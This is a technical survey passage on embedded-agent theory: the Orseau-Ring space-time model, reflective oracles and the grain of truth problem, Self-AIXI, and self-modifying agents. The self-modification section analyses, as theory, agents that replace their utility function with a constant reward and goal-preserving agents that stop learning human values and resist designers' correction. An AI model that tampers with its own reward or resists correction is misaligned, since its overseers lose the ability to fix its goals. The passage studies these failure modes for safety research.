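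$$V(\pi_t,h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h_{1:t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h_{1:t})\big].$$

Unlike AIXI, an agent computed by its environment can predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. But an environment that can read an agent's code can also discriminate against that agent. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives all other agents a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

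A space-embedded agent still has one supernatural advantage. A separate machine with unlimited power runs its code and returns the result immediately, so the code could even be that of AIXI. Space-time embedding removes this machine and has the environment run the agent:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The formula no longer has a separate term for the policy's output. Instead, $\pi_t$ now stands for the bits in the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\rho$ determines how they change. Orseau and Ring compare the environment to a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes on tapes. The agent begins as the contents of one tape, which the machine uses like any other working memory.

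The designers no longer need to limit computation per step, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute before the world changes. The agent may also improve the physical device that runs it. Soares's Heating Up game, which the usual UAI framework could not express, is easy to express here because $\rho$ can make the thermometer depend on how the agent computes its choice.

### Who chooses the program

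In the AIXI equation, a maximum appears at each of the agent's future turns. The space-time formula contains only sums, and the one maximum comes before the run begins:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le\tilde l}V(\pi_1).$$

Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program $\pi_1$ makes a genuine choice. Everything the agent "decides" later results from the environment's computation on those first bits. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the world's initial conditions. The maximum therefore describes the program ideal programmers would install, but not how any programmers arrive at it.

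The utility function is part of the measure and doesn't have to appear in the program, so a program can score well without representing the goal its designers judge it by.

The limit $\tilde l$ is the largest number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, because the programmers could keep adding prepared responses to further situations. A limit of 20 bits, for example, leaves about two million programs to compare, so a best one exists. The limit applies only to the initial program, which can grow once the environment starts running it.

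### Two programs in the same world

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

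The scores are easy to work out by hand in a much smaller world, where programs consist of the symbols H (heart), S (shield), B (builder) and a blank. Each symbol takes two bits. At every step, the world applies two rules in order.

1. With probability 1/2, a glider arrives. It destroys the shield if there is one, and otherwise destroys the whole program.
2. If the program contains a builder but no shield, the world adds a shield.

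Suppose the limit is four bits and the programmers are choosing between HS and HB. HS starts with a shield but cannot replace it, so it survives the first glider and dies at the second. Its probability of being alive is 1 after one step, 3/4 after two steps and 1/2 after three.

HB starts without a shield, so a glider destroys it in the first step with probability 1/2. Otherwise the world turns it into HBS, which is safe from then on because the builder replaces each lost shield before the next glider can arrive. HB is therefore alive with probability 1/2 after any number of steps.

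If $\gamma$ gives equal weight to a fixed number of steps and none to later ones, the score is the average probability of survival over those steps.

| Initial program | Length | Score over 3 steps | Score over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS | 4 bits | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| HB | 4 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HBS | 6 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Programmers who care about three steps should install HS, and those who care about ten should install HB. HB's slower start is a disadvantage because the world keeps changing while HB builds. HB also grows to six bits after the first step, although the programmers could write only four. If they could write six, they would start with HBS and avoid the slower start.

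### Does the model assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the space-time model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. They object that it does so by assuming very little, since the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They are not convinced that the result is a useful theory of intelligence.

The toy world shows why this objection is serious. HB can get the best score available to a four-bit program, but it learns nothing and makes no plans. In a quiet world, a heart inside a thick wall might outscore any program that thinks. Legg's measure also only ranks agents, but we know that AIXI ranks highest and how it learns and plans. Orseau and Ring have no comparable description of their highest-ranked program. They also admit that, for narrow AI, their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it hides the interaction loop, which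 makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

The best defence of the model is that it was meant to define a goal for designers, not to describe how an agent should work. Orseau and Ring say that it precisely represents the goal of anyone trying to build AGI in our world. The missing assumptions would then come from $\rho$ and $u$. They recommend thinking of $\rho$ as a universal distribution biased by everything the designers know about the real world. In that world, a program would probably have to learn a great deal to score well on a demanding goal. The model also accounts for limited computation, whereas Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computation the main weakness of reflective AIXI, the embedded alternative they favour.

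MIRI's researchers built on the model. In a working paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares call the model a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework. They then ask what happens when a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or, in MIRI's summary, prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself.

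This supports the reply, but it also supports the objection, because Fallenstein and Soares got their results only after specifying how the agent reasons. The reply works if Orseau and Ring's formula is a standard for judging programs. The formula is not detailed enough to be a theory of how intelligent agents work, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know far too little about $\rho$, the universe we live in, to solve the equation.

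### The four problem areas

The space-time model allows for every feature that *Embedded Agency* identifies as making embedded agents difficult, including that they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. It does much less to solve the problems the paper derives from those features.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a problem in decision theory with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. With enough time, it can prove that taking the ten would earn it nothing. This statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten, but the agent acts on it and takes the five. If utility is money, this program scores lower on Orseau and Ring's measure than one that simply takes the ten, so the programmers would install the program that takes the ten.

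This solves the programmers' problem but gives the program no way to compare its own options. Orseau and Ring say their framework gets around self-reference because the best program will deal with it to whatever extent is optimal for its environment. But the programmers are also inside the world, and if they can predict their own choice, they face the same difficulty.

Orseau and Ring state the problem of world-models but don't solve it. A program of at most $\tilde l$ bits has to cope with a world that may be vastly larger, and its score falls if it models that world badly. But the formula doesn't specify how a small program should represent a large world or handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. Calculating $V$ exactly can also take far more computation than the programmers have.

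The formula clearly expresses part of the problem of robust delegation. The programmers hand their goal to $\pi_1$, and the score depends on everything that $\pi_1$ later becomes. A program that improves itself but stops pursuing the goal will score badly if this lowers the utility. It is still an open question how the programmers could know this in advance, or how an agent could justify trusting a more capable successor. The model doesn't address where $u$ comes from or whether the agent would accept correction.

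The model does not address subsystem alignment. A part of the program could work against the rest, and any damage would lower the score, but Orseau and Ring do not define what counts as a part. They also treat the boundary between the agent and its environment as an open question, because the boundary may blur or disappear soon after the run begins.

### The model in the textbook

The verdict on the book's direct treatment of embeddedness is "partly incorporated", based mainly on Wyeth's remark. That remark could also be read as a recommendation of Orseau's papers, but the citation in the draft makes the verdict more plausible. If the book gives the value formulas, the verdict should be "incorporated", but this could not be checked.

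The length of the passage and its place in the book are also unverified. None of the book's chapter titles mentions embeddedness. In the draft, the citation comes shortly after Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, in the overview of the part on safety and discussion, which suggests that the passage is in chapter 15 or 16.

Hutter has since returned to the subject as a co-author of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which opens with the observation that standard reinforcement learning treats policies as separate from the world they inhabit. The paper appeared 18 months after the textbook, so it is not evidence of what the book contains.

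## Agents that can predict agents as powerful as themselves

Orseau and Ring dealt with embeddedness by dropping almost every assumption about the agent. Another line of work leaves AIXI nearly intact and enlarges the class of worlds it can consider to include worlds that contain agents like itself. This work addresses a problem from game theory that MIRI researchers did much to solve.

When AIXI plays a game, the other player is part of its environment. If the other player is also AIXI, that environment is outside $\mathcal{M}$, like any other world that contains a running AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives this as its example of something AIXI cannot model accurately. So neither AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict its opponent. The two agents might still play well, but the theory does not guarantee it.

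Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game will come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to another policy. The proof assumes that the players act optimally on their beliefs and have a grain of truth, which means that no player's prior rules out what the others actually do. The players don't need to know each other's policies.

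The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that makes this possible. If the players' priors cover a class $\mathcal{P}$, each player's best policy given its prior must also be in $\mathcal{P}$, or the other players' priors will give it zero probability.

Small classes with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every policy in the class cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. This policy is also in the class.

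Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. For example, a player who might be facing tit for tat can have reasons to resume cooperation after defecting, which the original policies never do. Including every possible policy doesn't help either, because there are too many for a useful prior. Hutter listed the problem as an open question in 2009, and several published impossibility results suggested that it might have no interesting solution.

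### Matching pennies

The difficulty is easiest to see in the game matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins the round if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose each player is a program that has the other's source code and runs it to predict what the other will do. Player 1 simulates player 2, which simulates player 1, and so on, so neither program ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by guessing what his opponent thinks he will think.

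Cutting the simulation short doesn't help. If player 1 expects heads, it shows heads. Player 2 foresees this and shows tails, so player 1 should switch to tails. Player 2 should then switch to heads, which returns them to the start. The players can't both be perfect predictors, because both would then win every round, and only one player can win each round.

Both players can avoid this difficulty by choosing each side with equal probability. Each then wins half the time whichever side it shows, so neither has a reason to change. A solution to the grain of truth problem therefore needs players who can predict each other's probabilities, and who randomize when a definite prediction would make itself false.

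### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle lets agents predict other agents as powerful as themselves. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein et al., 2015), a paper on the foundations of game theory, introduced the reflective kind.

A query to the oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$, when run on $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The complication is that $T$ may consult the same oracle while it runs. If $O(T,x,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers yes, the oracle is reflective when two conditions hold for every query:

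$$\Pr[T^O(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1,$$
$$\Pr[T^O(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

So the oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below $p$. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or randomize.

This exception avoids paradox when a program queries the oracle about itself, with $p = 1/2$, and then does the opposite of the answer. Such a program outputs 0 if the oracle answers that the program will probably output 1, and 1 otherwise.

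The oracle can't always say yes, because the program would then always output 0, and it can't always say no, because the program would then always output 1. Suppose instead that it says yes with probability $q$, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the oracle should have said yes every time. If $q$ is more than 1/2, the oracle should have said no every time. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the conditions don't restrict the oracle's answer in that case.

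If the threshold is $p = 0.3$ instead, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

The oracle also has some freedom when a program may never halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.3 and no for any $p$ above 0.5. In between, any answer is allowed. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

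*Reflective Oracles* includes a proof that such an oracle exists, although the proof gives no method for constructing one.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the ordinary programs in AIXI's hypothesis class with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent in this reflective variant of AIXI can consult the same oracle. Leike and colleagues then proved, in two main steps, that the approach solves the grain of truth problem.

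The universal mixture over the new class also belongs to that class once the oracle has filled in any missing probability, so an agent's beliefs are no harder to compute than the worlds they describe.

The best policy also has to be computable with the oracle. For two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V^*(\alpha) - V^*(\beta) + 1\big],$$

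where $V^*$ is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. No ordinary program can handle ties reliably, because it would have to calculate forever to confirm that two values are exactly equal. The oracle gives an answer anyway, and in a tie either action is fine.

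A single round of matching pennies illustrates this method. If player 2 shows heads with probability $y$, then heads is worth $y$ to player 1 and tails is worth $1-y$. The formula reduces to $y$, so player 1 asks the oracle whether player 2 will probably show heads. Player 2 asks the corresponding question about player 1 and does the opposite. This creates the same loop as the self-contradictory program, and the only consistent oracle answers are random ones that make each player show heads half the time.

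The resulting class contains every computable policy, and an optimal policy for every lower semicomputable prior over the class. An agent with a prior over this class has a grain of truth even if its world contains other agents of equal power. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes the same solution.

### How hard the oracle is to compute

A solution that relied on an arbitrarily powerful oracle would be less interesting, so Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program approximates it in stages.

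1. It lists all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage $k$, it picks provisional answers to the first $k$ queries, with probabilities in steps of $2^{-k}$.
3. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks whether the provisional answers violate either condition.
4. If they don't, it moves on to the next stage and refines them. If it finds no acceptable refinement, it goes back and tries other answers.

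Since a reflective oracle exists, some path through the stages never reaches a dead end. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program eventually stops revising the early answers.

A reflective oracle also cannot decide in general whether a program will halt, as Leike and colleagues show. If it could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and reliably do the opposite.

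This computability result is the main reason Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, since nobody has proved anything as good for the original AIXI.

### When the players don't know the game

An agent with a grain of truth may still play badly if it also has to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with a repeated game of matching pennies in which neither player knows what game it is playing or even that there is another player.

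In one example, player 1 endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two of every three rounds, and player 2 wins the other. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But under each player's prior, any departure from its routine will very likely lead to zero reward forever. Its current reward is better than that, so neither player experiments. Both act optimally given their beliefs, but they never get near an equilibrium.

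The remedy is to make the agents explore. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that there are limit-computable agents of this kind for which, in any computable game and for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to the others tends to 1.

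This guarantee covers only situations that occur. The agents may have bad responses to moves that nobody makes, because they never learn what those moves would lead to.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Hutter and six colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach to self-prediction. AIXI chooses each action by searching through all its possible futures, and it starts the search again after every new percept. Practical systems such as MuZero, which learned to play board games at a very high level, avoid much of this work by training a network to predict the moves a search would recommend. Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical agent that relies on this kind of learning as much as possible.

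Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ represents its beliefs about the environment, as in AIXI, and a new mixture $\zeta$ represents its beliefs about its own policy. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent plans only one step ahead. Its choice is at least as good as what it expected of itself, and the choice then becomes evidence about what it will do in future. Over time, the agent learns to expect better decisions of itself, which makes its estimates of value more accurate.

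Under certain conditions, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's tends to zero. One condition concerns actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose a door leads to a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and the agent gets a reward of 0.6 for staying outside. AIXI values the door at 1, because it knows it will choose well. If Self-AIXI thinks it is equally likely to choose either, it values the door at 0.5 and stays outside. It could then go on underestimating itself, because it never sees what it would have chosen. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't underestimate itself much more for actions it doesn't take than for actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases.

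The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, which is the grain of truth problem again. Catt and colleagues left the choice of policy class to later work. They tested an approximation of Self-AIXI against a similar approximation of AIXI, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

### What entered the textbook

Wyeth reports that Hutter and colleagues integrated work from Leike's thesis and papers in many places. He singles out the discussion of the grain of truth problem and refers to a section on it. Hutter and colleagues list the problem, as "GoT", among the advanced topics that make the new book harder in some respects than the 2004 monograph. It would fit naturally in chapter 10, which covers multiple agents, but neither source gives a chapter number.

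The verdict on this criticism is therefore "incorporated", though this is partly an inference, because neither source mentions reflective oracles. Leike's solution depends on them and was the only general solution available in 2024, so a section based on his work could hardly leave them out. Fallenstein and Taylor were at MIRI when they worked on that solution, which makes this the clearest case of a MIRI result entering the book.

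The section more likely presents the result as game theory than as an answer to embeddedness, though this is unverified. Leike and colleagues introduce it as a problem about several learning agents, and the textbook's keywords include "games and multi-agent systems". Wyeth mentions embeddedness only in connection with Orseau's work. Fallenstein and colleagues, in contrast, began with the complaint that a real agent cannot be more powerful than the world it is embedded in. A student might learn the mathematics from the textbook without finding out that it answers one of the main objections to AIXI.

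No available account of the book mentions Self-AIXI, so whether the book covers it is also unverified. Chapter 9, on alternatives to AIXI, would be a suitable place for it.

### Repairs to the 2016 solution

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the grain of truth problem in a 2025 paper. In the forum post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth called the paper a "journal version" of the 2016 one, although no journal had published it yet.

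The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. It stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result for known games followed immediately, but Wyeth and colleagues say that it neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies that the proof needs. They do both, and they also correct the claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

Their theorem concerns players who know the rules of a computable repeated game and have a broad prior over each other's policies. With probability 1, such players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. This result is surprising for a game like matching pennies, where players randomize in equilibrium, because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the deterministic versions of the optimal policies may not belong to the class. They also construct a version of Self-AIXI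 with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which fills the gap that Catt and colleagues left.

The result assumes that all the players consult the same reflective oracle. Many oracles satisfy the two conditions, and they can differ in how they settle the open cases. For example, if two players both win when their coins match, both showing heads is an equilibrium and so is both showing tails. A shared oracle can determine which equilibrium they expect. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle. It is not obvious what would serve as that oracle for machines built by different people.

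### Agents that learn about others from themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote after the textbook, explicitly connects this work to embedded agency. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. Like joint AIXI, an agent in their framework predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Unlike joint AIXI, it has a grain of truth, because its hypotheses have access to a reflective oracle.

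Since a universe includes the agent, the agent's own actions can be evidence about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of an AI system that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. If the agent treats its choice as independent of its copy's, it always does better by defecting. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that the copy will make the same choice, it expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from cooperating and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 from defecting.

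Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses is enough to produce this kind of reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding a second copy of the agent to a universe lengthens the universe's description by only a few bits, whereas adding a particular unrelated agent of the same size lengthens it by about 1,000. They prove that, under a prior that favors simple hypotheses in this way, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

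However, some information may not be enough for cooperation. With the rewards above, the agent will cooperate only if it thinks there is more than a 71% chance that the other will act as it does, and the theorem doesn't establish how strong the link between their actions will be.

The convergence result has a similar limit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs about how its behaviour relates to that of the others. They also define a stronger equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but their proof covers only the subjective one. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that two similar agents will cooperate, although they may.

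### Unlimited computation

Wyeth and Hutter see the need for unlimited computation as the main weakness of reflective AIXI. Self-AIXI and the universal agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe share this weakness. Limit-computability helps less in practice than one might hope, because a program can run for a year and produce an approximate answer without providing any way to tell how accurate it is.

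The limitation also means that the work answers only part of MIRI's criticism. Reflective AIXI can include an agent as powerful as itself among its hypotheses, which answers the complaint about $\mathcal{M}$. But Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to rely on a rough model of it, whereas Reflective AIXI is as powerful as its world and never needs a rough model. It also would not benefit from a faster processor, so Wyeth and Hutter say that it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself. Its value formula is the same as AIXI's, so it still assumes that nothing in the world can change its policy.

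## Self-modification

The value formulas of AIXI and reflective AIXI don't account for a robot changing its own policy by opening its casing or logging in to its own computer.

Changing an agent's policy, changing its utility function and changing its code are different things. A new policy makes the agent act differently after at least one history. A new utility function gives it a different goal, and usually a different policy as a result. New code may change neither, since a program rewritten to run twice as fast can still choose the same action after every history. Learning doesn't count as self-modification. A policy maps whole histories to actions, so a chess program that improves over a thousand games can follow the same policy throughout.

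In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), published a year before their space-time model, Orseau and Ring studied agents that can rewrite their own code. They modified AIXI so that the agent could replace its own program and the environment could read that program but not alter it. In their Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent very high reward for replacing its program with one too crude to do anything clever. If the offer is the maximum reward forever, an agent that cares only about reward and believes the offer should accept, because no other future has more reward. An agent that values learning has a reason to refuse, because the new program would learn nothing.

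The agent that accepts the modification knows exactly what it will become, so better foresight would not change its decision. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it a different goal.

### Choosing the next policy or the next goal

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails. Hutter was one of the four authors, and the work grew out of a workshop in the MIRI-supported MIRIx series.

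In the policy model, one of two models of self-modification, an action has two parts, $a_t = (\check a_t, p_{t+1})$. The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment, and $p_{t+1}$ names the policy that will choose the next action. Computer programs are the natural choice of names. The model uses names because a policy must specify, after every history, which policy comes next. If the agent could choose among all policies directly, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible, so some policies have no name.

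In the utility model, the action is $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$, and from the next step the agent acts optimally for its new utility function $u_{t+1}$. Choosing a utility function is no more restrictive than choosing a policy directly, because for any ordinary policy there is a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 otherwise. An agent can reach the policy by adopting that utility function.

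Both models let the agent make any available modification at any time. Real agents have less freedom, but a guarantee that covers the freest agent also covers them. Neither model allows someone else to change the agent, whereas Orseau and Ring's space-time model does.

### Three value functions

Whether an agent uses this freedom depends on how it calculates the value of a modification. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to do it:

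$$Q^{\text{he}}(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h_{1:t})+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{1:t})\big]$$
$$Q_t^{\text{ig}}(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_{1:t})+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{1:t})\big]$$
$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_{1:t})+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h_{1:t})\big]$$

Each $Q$ is the value of taking action $a_t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent judges the whole future by its current utility function $u_t$, but assumes that it will keep following its current policy $\pi$. A realistic agent also uses $u_t$, but accounts for the fact that it will follow the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$.

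Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a certain command that replaces its utility function with one that is always 1.

For example, suppose serious play averages 0.8 per step under the original utility function and careless play averages 0.1. After the change, the agent values all moves equally, so suppose it plays carelessly. It plays seriously at the current step whether or not it makes the change. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant utility of 1 per step gives a total discounted utility of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

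| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step and makes the change. The ignorant agent expects to play serious chess whatever happens to its utility function, so it values both options equally. The realistic agent expects a utility of 0.8 now and careless play afterwards, for a total value of 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7. The change is actually worth 1.7 for the other two agents as well, when measured by the original utility function, which is the designers' standard.

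### What the theorems establish

For each kind of agent, Everitt and colleagues prove a general result.

- Hedonistic agents: a policy that always sets the utility function to 1 has the highest possible value after every history. Its moves in the world can be anything at all.
- Ignorant agents: if two policies differ only in a self-modification at one step, they have the same value. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident.
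- Realistic agents: if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally. If it chose a successor that acts suboptimally after even one possible percept, the expected value would fall, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore chooses a successor that also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice.

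Under the theorem, a realistic agent may still install faster code, or a policy that would behave badly only in situations that will never arise. The designers also don't have to penalize self-modification in the utility function, which would be hard to do without ruling out useful changes. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but this also holds for ignorant agents, which may just as easily pick a harmful policy. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense.

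AIXI's value formula is ignorant, because it assumes that $\pi$ will choose every future action. The dualism that MIRI criticizes therefore makes AIXI indifferent to changes that could ruin it. Wyeth's redefinition of AIXI, in which the agent learns from harmless damage, is one way to reduce this indifference.

If designers build a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns about human values, it will want to modify itself to stop learning, because its future self would otherwise pursue different goals. A realistic agent may also remove its own exploration by Thompson sampling, which usually lowers expected utility. Leike and colleagues needed this kind of exploration to get good behaviour in unknown games. An agent that protects its goal will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in it.

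### When the goal is not worth keeping

Omohundro presented goal preservation as a general drive. The 2016 theorem makes it depend on three conditions.

- The agent foresees how each modification will change its later behaviour.
- It judges the future by its current utility function.
- Neither its utility nor its percepts depend on the modifications themselves, apart from their effect on its actions.

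Ignorant agents violate the foresight condition, and hedonistic agents violate the utility condition. The percept condition is easier to overlook, and Everitt and colleagues call it mainly technical. It fails when other agents can read the agent's code and respond to it.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Suppose the other player inspects the agent's goals and cooperates only with agents that care about keeping promises. The agent will get 0.2 if it keeps its selfish goal and 0.6 if it adopts a goal that includes keeping promises. The change is better even by its old goal, so a realistic agent would make it.

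In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues mention such a case, in which an agent changes its goals to always honour contracts so that others become more willing to deal with it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, likewise suggest that an AGI might change its utility function to cooperate and bargain better. Such cases may be common where many AI systems can inspect one another.

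### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that optimizes almost perfectly can still be far from safe.

They give the realistic agent one of four defects: choosing actions slightly worse than the best one, a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or the wrong discount factor. They then ask how much value the agent can lose, in the worst case, from step $t$ onwards.

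If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$, the loss can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. The first term grows exponentially with time, and the second is the most that an agent can have to lose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent can have at most 10. The bound on the loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.7 at step 20 and about 6.1 at step 40. From step 45 it covers everything.

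Discounting explains the growth. At the first step, a loss of 6.1 at step 40 counts for only 6.1 × 0.9³⁹, or about 0.1. An agent that tolerates errors of that size may therefore install a successor that will behave terribly from step 40. An agent that could not modify itself would choose again at step 40, and any error would then be small as measured from that step. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

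The other three defects do not get worse over time. An agent that optimizes perfectly for a slightly wrong goal has no reason to install a successor with a different one, so its goal does not become more wrong. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents of this kind.

That is a conclusion about drift, and the initial loss can still be large. For wrong beliefs, the bound is

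$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which comes to about 9.5 out of 10 with the same numbers. For a wrong utility function, it is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 2 out of 10. An agent with inaccurate beliefs could therefore do nearly as badly on its first day as an imperfect optimizer does after 45 steps.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. They also leave out human operators who could correct such an agent. But all real machines are imperfect optimizers, so the 2016 theorem can't serve as a guarantee for any real machine.

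### Successors that the agent cannot simulate

MIRI's researchers were concerned with a different gap in the argument: an agent determined to keep its goal may still be unable to tell whether a proposed successor will pursue it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, lists "Goal Stability" and "Vingean Reflection" as separate topics in its map of safety research.

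A beginner who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster would play as well as the grandmaster. The beginner can't do this, but may still be confident that the grandmaster will win. Vingean reflection is the problem of how an AI system could have well-founded confidence of this sort in a successor more capable than itself.

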